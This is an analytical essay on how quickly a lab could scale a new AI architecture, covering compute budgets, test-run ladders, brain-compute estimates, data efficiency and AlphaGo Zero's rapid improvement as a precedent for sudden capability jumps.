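In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving users. Only a small part of the R&D half trains the models that the public sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, generating training text with models, and models that were never released.

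These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation probably differ. Chips do less useful work per hour in experiments, where they sit idle between runs and jobs fail, than in a final run that engineers have tuned.

If half of OpenAI's chips were used for research at the end of 2025, its research had about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If final training runs took 9.6% of that, as in 2024, they would use about 84,000, averaged over the year, and leave nearly 800,000 for other research. OpenAI could have moved 200,000 of those to a new architecture without turning away any users, by giving up about a quarter of the compute for its other research.

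### Why installed chips are not idle

Demand for AI has kept chips busy and expensive. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster during peak hours.

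Data centers have some spare capacity. Their average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. But the spare capacity is scattered across many machines and hours, so it is little help to a training run that needs all its chips at once for weeks.

Contracts also limit what a lab can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, which have also promised chips to other customers. Even a lab that owns a data center may have rented it out. SpaceXAI rents all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2.

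Location limits how much compute can be redirected more than contracts do. At the end of 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of those running worldwide. Nobody can quickly gather many more in one place, because each site has power and cooling for a limited number of chips.

Training one model across several sites requires very fast links between them. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and must exchange two bytes per parameter after every update. That is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a terabit-per-second link. If the calculation for each update took 20 seconds, the chips could spend nearly half their time waiting. Engineers can reduce the wait by exchanging data less often or overlapping the exchange with calculation, but they would have to make those techniques work for the new architecture too. Even the chips within one site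 may not form a single network, since Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center whether or not they are connected for training.

Finally, a lab that had written its new kernels for Nvidia chips would have to rewrite them to use New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, or Google's compute, which is mainly TPUs.

### What a convinced lab could displace

None of these limits would stop a lab that believed it had found a breakthrough, because it could cancel other work. Companies already move compute towards whatever they value most. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Meta had split its chips about evenly between advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but in late 2025 it gave advanced AI much higher priority. Anthropic agreed to pay a rival lab up to $15 billion a year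 for the use of an entire data center, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2.

In these examples, companies moved compute to products that customers already wanted or to a kind of AI that already worked. They would have less reason to move it to an unproven architecture. Still, the cost of trying one at full scale is modest for a leading lab. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu use, 200,000 H100s cost $7 million to $14 million a day. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as large as the largest known run, would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the run would use 1% to 2% of that year's compute budget.

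DeepMind might be able to redirect more compute, because Google owns about three times as much as DeepMind uses. But Google would have to break commitments to cloud customers or weaken the services that earn its advertising revenue to free up the rest. It would be very unlikely to do that because of promising results from a small experiment, and it wouldn't need to, since DeepMind's own share is ample for a run of this size.

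Colossus 2 could also support a training run ten times larger than the largest known one, performing about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI has noted that data centers kept growing while the growth of training runs slowed, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. This is close to the measurable sense of "overhang", which is how far developers could quickly scale up their largest runs.

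### The ladder of test runs

A careful developer would train a series of larger and larger models, each perhaps ten times the size of the last in compute. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the size Colossus 1 reached in February 2025, shows how long the steps take. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

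The table also shows two slower cases. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on H800s. The developer would get 2% utilisation from code that ran 20 times slower than well-tuned code, which is Byrnes's guess for a first attempt.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 40% | Time at 15% | Time at 2% | Rental cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² | 10 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 hours | $50,000–100,000 |
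| 5 × 10²³ | 1.7 hours | 4.6 hours | 35 hours | $0.5–1 million |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 17 hours | 46 hours | 14 days | $5–10 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 7 days | 19 days | 145 days | $50–100 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 72 days | 193 days | 4 years | $0.5–1 billion |

In practice, a developer would do the small runs on part of the cluster, because a small model can't keep 200,000 chips busy. The first step would take 17 hours on 2,000 chips.

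At 40% utilisation, the four smaller steps together take about eight days of the whole cluster's time and cost about a ninth as much as the last step, so a lab has little reason to skip them. Going straight from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would save a week of machine time but risk up to a billion dollars on settings the lab had never tried near that size. Slow code would change the plan more than a shortage of chips. At 2% utilisation, the first three steps are still practical, but the lab would have to improve its code before the last one.

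Most of the elapsed time is the time people take to interpret each result, find the faults and choose the next settings. Large runs also go wrong in ways that small ones don't. For example, the error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra began to diverge, and one of the modifications Zhao and colleagues tested failed only at 3 billion parameters. When a chip breaks, engineers can usually resume from a saved copy of the model and lose only hours, but a fault in the design can force them to start again.

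Suppose the lab needs a month of analysis and repair after each of the four smaller steps, and the final run fails halfway and has to restart. On 200,000 H100s, the whole ladder takes almost eight months. On all of Colossus 2, which is more than seven times as fast, it takes four and a half months, four of them spent on analysis and repair. More chips would help further only if the lab used them to find faults sooner, for instance by testing many settings at once.

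The month per step is an assumption, and an unfamiliar architecture might take much longer. But by this estimate, a lab could go from a convincing prototype to a full-scale run within a year, and the ten months from o1 to Grok 4 also suggest that this is possible. Going much faster would require the method to work at every size with almost no fixes.

### How many copies the chips could run

Once a lab has a finished model, it can use many more of the world's chips, because copies don't have to exchange data constantly. Each copy needs one chip or a small group of them, and these can be in any data center. The number of copies is

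N = chips × speed per chip × utilisation / operations a second per copy

If thought at human speed takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, one H100 at full utilisation can run about one copy. The table applies the formula to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so 10% utilisation is more realistic than 100%.

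| FLOP a second per copy | World's chips, full use | World's chips, 10% use | OpenAI's chips, 10% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 billion | 160 million | 17 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 160 million | 16 million | 1.7 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 16 million | 1.6 million | 170,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 17,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,700 |

The assumption about how much compute matches a human brain matters far more than the size of the fleet, which grows two- or threefold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which would multiply the world figures by about six. Even with 48 million H100s at 40% utilisation, Byrnes's forecast of hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would require each copy to run on about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less.

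Companies might voluntarily switch chips to running such copies. A copy that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour in chip rent at full utilization, and $15 to $30 at 10% utilization. If it could do the work of a skilled professional, many customers who now rent chips for other purposes would run it instead. They could do so only once the lab allowed it, and rents would rise as they competed for chips.

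Memory can greatly reduce these numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.3 terabytes a second. If a model's parameters fill half of that memory, at one byte each, reading them takes 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so about 150 copies would need to share each reading to keep the chip fully used. If each copy stores a context of 100,000 tokens as compactly as DeepSeek-V3 does, it needs 7 gigabytes, and the other half of the memory holds only five copies. Operators can do better by spreading one model over many chips, but memory is often still the limit, so AI 2027's forecast uses the speed of memory, not arithmetic, to estimate how many research agents a lab could run.

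Copies of a language model can share one set of parameters because the parameters stay fixed while the model is in use. If a learner like the one Byrnes describes changed as it gained experience, as it might, each copy would need its own parameters. A copy with a trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 13 H100s. The 16 million running at the end of 2025 would then hold about 1.2 million copies, no matter how little arithmetic each one needed.

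## What the brain's efficiency says about better algorithms

The estimate used above, that human thought takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, also supports the main argument that much better learning algorithms exist. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It needs at most about a billion seconds of experience, or 32 years, to reach adult ability, and the instructions for building it fit in a genome of about 3 billion DNA letters. Language models use far more electricity, calculation and text, and still can't do some things that people can. Evolution therefore seems to have produced a way of learning that AI researchers have not yet discovered. A company that discovered it could run it on chips the company already owns.

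### Estimating the brain's compute

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each one:

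low end: 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP a second

high end: 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

Calculating when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP a second per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within this range too, though he is less sure. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

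Other methods give less precise answers. Carlsmith's summary of the report describes estimates that start from the retina, whose function researchers can partly reproduce, and scale up to the whole brain. Scaling up an old estimate that covers only the detection of edges and motion gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's actual output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The energy needed to erase information sets an upper limit. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

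All these figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but not the minimum needed.

Byrnes thinks far fewer FLOP would do. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he uses the lower synapse count and 1 FLOP per spike, and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP a second as a very conservative upper limit. He expects the requirement to fall perhaps another 100-fold, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would need vastly more to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The analogy is sound, but Byrnes says he offers no justification for the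 factor of 100.

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that human-level AI could run at human speed on a PC with one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers missed some principle the brain uses and made up for it with much more compute. Early human-level AI would then be inefficient, as Greenblatt expects.

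### Five hundred lifetimes in one training run

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used such estimates in a 2020 report on when developers would be able to train transformative AI. One of her reference points, the "lifetime anchor", is the compute a brain uses while growing up. With Carlsmith's likely figure, this is

10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the estimate for the brain. The ratio depends heavily on that estimate.

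| Estimate | FLOP a second | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Lifetimes in the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith, likely figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

If a model trained with 500 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime lacks an ability that people acquire, the brain's way of learning has a compute-equivalent gain of at least 500 for that ability. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a gain of 500 equals 2.3 years of ordinary progress, a gain of 5 equals seven months, and a gain of 50,000 equals four years. The comparison doesn't work for factual knowledge, because a large model has learned far more facts than any person, and much of its training went into learning them.

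The brain's advantage seems to be in learning, because it doesn't clearly use less computation per thought. Byrnes compares GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that he thinks does similar work. A thought lasting 0.3 seconds would take that part of the cortex about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, while GPT-3 needs about a tenth of that for one step, even including the computation to learn from that step.

Raising an engineer to the age of 20 also takes only about 20 times the compute of one year's work. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people argue that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that for unrelated reasons. On this view, the brain is an unusually large network trained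 on very little data.

### Energy and data

A new architecture would affect the brain's advantages in energy, compute and data differently, though people often combine them into one argument. Over a billion seconds, a 20-watt brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1 kilowatt, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 350 million kilowatt-hours. That is roughly 60,000 times the brain's energy for 500 times its compute. The remaining factor of about 125 comes from hardware, since the brain performs more operations per joule than the chip. Better software can't remove that factor, and better chips take years to develop.

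The difference in data is larger still. *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a forum post, roughly estimates how many words a child hears, assuming one word a second for six hours a day, or 7.9 million words a year. At that rate, a person hears about 160 million words by age 20. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, about 125,000 times as many. Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who also works on machine learning, calculates a much higher limit in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). Someone who read nonstop for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10 billion words, a two-thousandth of Nemotron's total.

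| Resource | One person | Large AI model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known run) | 500 |
| Energy | 5,600 kWh | 350 million kWh (the same run on H100s) | 60,000 |
| Language | 160 million words heard by age 20 | 20 trillion tokens (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 125,000 |

What people learn through their senses may explain some of the difference in data. Millidge estimates that a person who sees 60 images a second for 80 years sees 2.5 billion images, but 80 years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so the total is about 150 billion images. The writer Gwern doubts that rich sensory data explains much. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, he points out that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

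People also choose what to learn, by exploring or asking questions. Millidge gives this as one reason people may need less data, and Gwern agrees that in theory it could account for the whole difference. But the data children actually get from what they choose to explore doesn't seem especially valuable to Gwern.

The brain's size explains only part of the difference. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers fitted the formula

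L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. At the best balance between N and D for a given amount of compute, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no A term, so it could reach the same error with a smaller dataset, D′:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio is about 8.5. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* likewise estimates the saving at about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold to millionfold difference between people and models.

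Gwern suggests that the rest comes from how the brain trains. He proposes training very large networks with unusually big, noisy updates, so that they forget most details and eventually settle on general rules. He expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training. If he is right, a data-efficient method could look useless for most of a training run, as Byrnes predicts for other reasons.

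Comparisons of single skills exaggerate the difference. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need enormous amounts of data. The June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the teenager has had almost two decades of general training. A critic accepted this but replied that AI still hasn't reached AGI. The totals in the table include those two decades, and the difference is still large.

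Of the three kinds of efficiency, compute efficiency affects a sudden jump most directly, because it determines what installed chips can train. Data efficiency could matter nearly as much if developers ran short of useful text or wanted AI to learn jobs for which little data exists. But a method can save data by using more compute, for example by training a larger network or training on the same text many times. Such a method would bring no compute-equivalent gain where data was already plentiful.

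### What evolution had already learned

Evolution in effect trained the newborn brain over millions of lifetimes, so the compute a brain uses in one lifetime may greatly understate what developers would need.

Byrnes mostly rejects this view, and the size of the genome supports him. The genome holds about 6 billion bits (two per DNA letter), or less than 800 megabytes. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome can't store a finished set of connection strengths the way a trained model stores its parameters. It can specify a learning algorithm, the brain's layout, some settings and some innate drives. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the equivalents by trial and error.

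But even a short instruction, like the Chinchilla correction, can take a lot of compute to find. Built-in assumptions can also greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. In simple video games, a program with built-in knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals learned almost as efficiently as people. People do much worse on equally hard problems when their usual assumptions no longer help. These results don't show how much of this knowledge people inherit and how much they learn in early childhood.

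A compact genome is also weak evidence that the brain's algorithm differs from current ones. The program that trains a transformer is short too, and the model's knowledge comes from its data.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader asked Greenblatt why AGI should need about as much compute as one human lifetime rather than something closer to evolution's total. Greenblatt gave some weight to both estimates, but less to evolution's total because evolution is so inefficient. The reader replied that evolution also had far more data. If the higher estimate is closer to the truth, developers would need far more compute than any existing data center can supply, unless they could copy what evolution found without repeating its search.

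### Fitting the brain's operations onto chips

Even if Byrnes has counted the brain's operations correctly, chips may perform them inefficiently. A reply to his *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts his estimate of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second but notes that these operations are very sparse, with only a few synapses active at any moment. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers that are mostly in use.

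Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and graphics chips, allows for this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He estimates that matching the brain's sparse operations might take 10¹⁶ ordinary FLOP a second, and that a lifetime of learning would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs. By that estimate, the largest known training run used as much compute as 5 to 500 lifetimes of learning.

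Memory could be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. If every spike arriving at a synapse required reading one byte, 30 H100s could read fast enough to keep up with one brain. Many copies learning together could share each read, but all the parameters would still have to be stored.

Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first put the limit at about 10 gigabytes, but raised it to 100 after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. At the new limit, the knowledge would no longer fit on one gaming card or one H100, but it would fit on two H100s, and Byrnes kept his original forecast.

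At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 1,250 H100s cost $45,000 to $90,000 a day. That is much more than Byrnes's ten H100s would cost and too much for a hobbyist, but trivial for a leading lab. If brain-like learning needs that much memory, his prediction about a basement becomes much less likely, while a jump at a large lab remains almost as likely.

### How much the cortex resembles a neural network

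The brain is weaker evidence for an undiscovered algorithm if AI researchers have already found much of what the cortex does. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes Millidge as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

Millidge supports this view by comparing parts of the brain with AI models that do similar things. He counts each synapse as one parameter and assumes 1,000 per neuron, so the cortex's 16 billion neurons have about 16 trillion parameters. The main language areas would have 400 to 700 billion, similar to the 540 billion in Google's PaLM. The hearing areas would have 700 billion to a trillion, but OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech at close to human accuracy with only 1.2 billion. Hearing involves much more than transcription, and Millidge says his figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. Still, they aren't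 evidence that the brain uses its parameters much better than current networks do. He thinks the brain's advantage is more likely to be in learning from less data.

Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes a study by researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, which found that activity in language models correlates strongly with activity in the brain's language network. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), an interviewer asked the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf how he knew such matches weren't superficial. He said that researchers compare a model with a brain much as they would compare two brains.

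Other experts think artificial neurons are based on a mistaken idea of real ones. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the 1940s model they came from was "complete rubbish". Both views could be partly right, because a network built on a poor model of a single cell can still represent words much as people do. But similar representations don't show that two systems learn in the same way or equally fast, and learning speed matters most for a new architecture.

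Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who has modelled deeper parts of the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack an equivalent of those deeper regions. If that is right, AGI would probably be a language model with additions. Developers could then build it quickly, but they would already have useful weaker versions.

### Cannell's argument from physical limits

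Cannell thinks a sudden leap far beyond human ability is unlikely because the brain is already close to the best practical design, meaning that engineers couldn't improve one property, such as energy use, without worsening another, such as size or speed. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow.

Cannell replies that a brain using 10 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second uses 10⁻¹³ joules for each one. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each operation to read from memory, multiply and write the result. He thinks conventional computing can't do this reliably with so little energy. Computers that avoid erasing information might manage it, but he expects them to be enormous, slow or fragile.

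That is a strong argument that a brain could not run on a millionth of the energy, but it is weak evidence about algorithms. Byrnes points out that neurons spend much of their energy carrying signals along fibres, which moves information without calculating anything. An efficient circuit can also run a wasteful program. A new architecture could therefore need far fewer operations even if nobody could reduce the energy each operation uses.

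Cannell separately argues that AI researchers are unlikely to suddenly find an algorithm that is many orders of magnitude better. Evolution tried many kinds of brain over hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, which he thinks AI researchers have now rediscovered. He also notes that programmers reached the limits of each new generation of video-game hardware within a few years.

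However, Cannell says he has found possible improvements of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, most of which he thinks developers will need just to reach powerful AGI. A new architecture might cause a gain of that size, a hundredfold to a thousandfold, on existing chips. His argument therefore counts mainly against AI going far beyond the brain within days, and much less against a jump from current models to something like the brain's efficiency.

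One critic objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans, whose brains are no more efficient than other animals' but who achieved far more. Cannell attributes human achievement to slightly enlarged primate brains and the acquisition of language and culture, a change he thinks can happen only once. He would take a sudden leap more seriously if, among other things, there were evidence that matching the brain needs only the low end of his compute range, which a successful brain-like algorithm could provide.

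### When someone might find it

The brain can show that an algorithm is possible, but not when anyone will discover it. At Carlsmith's likely figure for the brain's compute, GPT-4's training run in 2022 used about 20 human lifetimes' worth. The largest developers have therefore had at least one lifetime's worth of compute since then, so if they still have no brain-like algorithm, they lack the idea or the engineering rather than the chips.

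More people can now afford the compute to look for the brain's core algorithm. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of brain compute, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if progress in language models stalled. Another commenter was more sceptical because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm.

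If the first working version is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as Greenblatt expects, training it would take 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Carlsmith's likely figure for the brain's compute. That is only twice the largest known training run, so a leading lab could train it on the chips it already has. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would still be possible afterwards.

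## Jumps produced by new methods: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2

The brain is evidence that a much better way of learning exists, but not of how quickly AI would improve once someone found it. DeepMind found much better methods in two narrow fields, the board game Go and the prediction of protein shapes, and ran them on chips that already existed. AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in October 2015, at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions for many proteins nearly matched laboratory measurements.

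### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can examine every continuation. From 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick simulated games from a position and spends more time on the moves that lead to wins.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network first learned to imitate moves from 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

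Go programs are compared by Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives a 76% chance of winning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported the ratings of AlphaGo's later versions in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. All the programs had about five seconds per move.

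| Program | Date | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | Before AlphaGo | 1,298 | 16 CPUs |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo, single machine | October 2015 | 2,890 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

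Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in 2015, was rated 2,908. The best human player, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700 in 2017, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*.

The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about four amateur ranks at 230 points each. If earlier programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year, it was about four years ahead, and the version that played Fan Hui was more than five years ahead. These figures are rough because ranks and ratings don't correspond exactly and games between related programs may exaggerate their differences.

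Most of the gain came from the networks. Without either network, AlphaGo was rated 1,457. Adding the policy network raised its rating to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. Using 22 times as many GPUs during play added only about 250 points.

Few of the ideas in AlphaGo were new. Other programs already combined tree search with predictions of expert moves, and researchers had published convolutional networks that played Go without searching. One of these networks won 11% of its games against the Go program Pachi, while AlphaGo's policy network, also playing without search, won 85%. DeepMind started the project around 2014 and took less than two years to combine these ideas into a program that could beat a professional. Anyone following the research could have seen the individual techniques improving, but nobody outside DeepMind had seen them combined in a program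 this strong.

Training AlphaGo took little compute by later standards. Silver and colleagues used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the policy network on human games, one day to improve it through self-play and one week to train the value network. Assuming each GPU did 2 × 10¹² useful operations a second, which is a guess for hardware of that time, the total was about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding the compute used to play games for training data. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 800 times as much, according to the estimate compared with GPT-3 earlier.

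### AlphaGo Zero's three days

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started with random moves and used a single network that took a position and returned move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Before each move, a search guided by this network ran 1,600 simulations and produced better probabilities, π. After the game, the program knew the actual winner, z, and adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

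l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

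The first run took three days, but that understates the effort because many machines played at once. The run included 4.9 million games. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, one machine would have needed about nine years, so more than 1,000 must have been playing in parallel. An outsider would have seen a very sudden improvement, but only because DeepMind had enough chips to do years of practice in days.

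Architecture accounted for a large part of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training method. Replacing the old convolutional design with a residual network, whose shortcuts carry information past some layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. DeepMind took the residual design from image recognition, where researchers had introduced it about a year before AlphaGo Master used it. A better architecture can therefore bring a large gain quickly when it fits the existing hardware and training method.

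The paper also tests whether imitation helps a weak system. A network of the same design that learned from human games was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. DeepMind had used imitation in every earlier version, as Greenblatt would expect. But AlphaGo Zero soon did better without it, which fits Byrnes's comparison of his new paradigm to AlphaZero.

### How much compute separated skilled from superhuman play

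Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero's first learning curve to estimate how fast a system might pass through the human range. Its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human, between hours 15 and 40. If 100,000 to a million people play Go seriously, he calculates that this is a gain of 1.9 standard deviations of human skill. Compute increased 2.7-fold over the same hours, so a tenfold increase would bring

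1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations

Greenblatt thinks the true figure is lower, perhaps 2 to 4. A curve from a single training run can make progress look too fast, partly because developers reduce the learning rate as training continues and partly because the best network size depends on the amount of compute. The larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, passed through the human range much more slowly.

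He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it. He estimates that crossing this gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. His range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute implies slightly wider limits, about 24-fold to 560-fold.

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a developer who had to wait for ordinary progress would need 1.3 years for a 30-fold increase and 2.1 years for a 300-fold increase. A developer with enough idle or redirected chips could make the whole increase in one run. In a 72-day run at constant speed, the system would take between six hours and 2.4 days to reach skilled human level, then become superhuman over the rest of the run.

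For more general AI, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute when systems match top human experts. At that rate, the same gap would take 38,000 times as much compute, or almost four years of ordinary progress. The disagreement about a jump in a single training run therefore depends on whether a new paradigm would improve with compute as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did, or closer to the rate he expects for general AI.

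### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether one AI project could suddenly overtake all the others. Hanson thought an intelligent system would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized components, which competing groups would develop and trade. He therefore expected that no single group would get far ahead through one insight.

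In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new program was evidence against this view. It had a simple design, used no human games and surpassed thousands of years of human knowledge of the game in days. DeepMind did not need to buy components from rivals. He added that AlphaGo's progress had been faster than he had expected.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer scientists had long been producing simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than people, for example, but these tools have not added up to general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was the last, or nearly the last, one needed for general intelligence.

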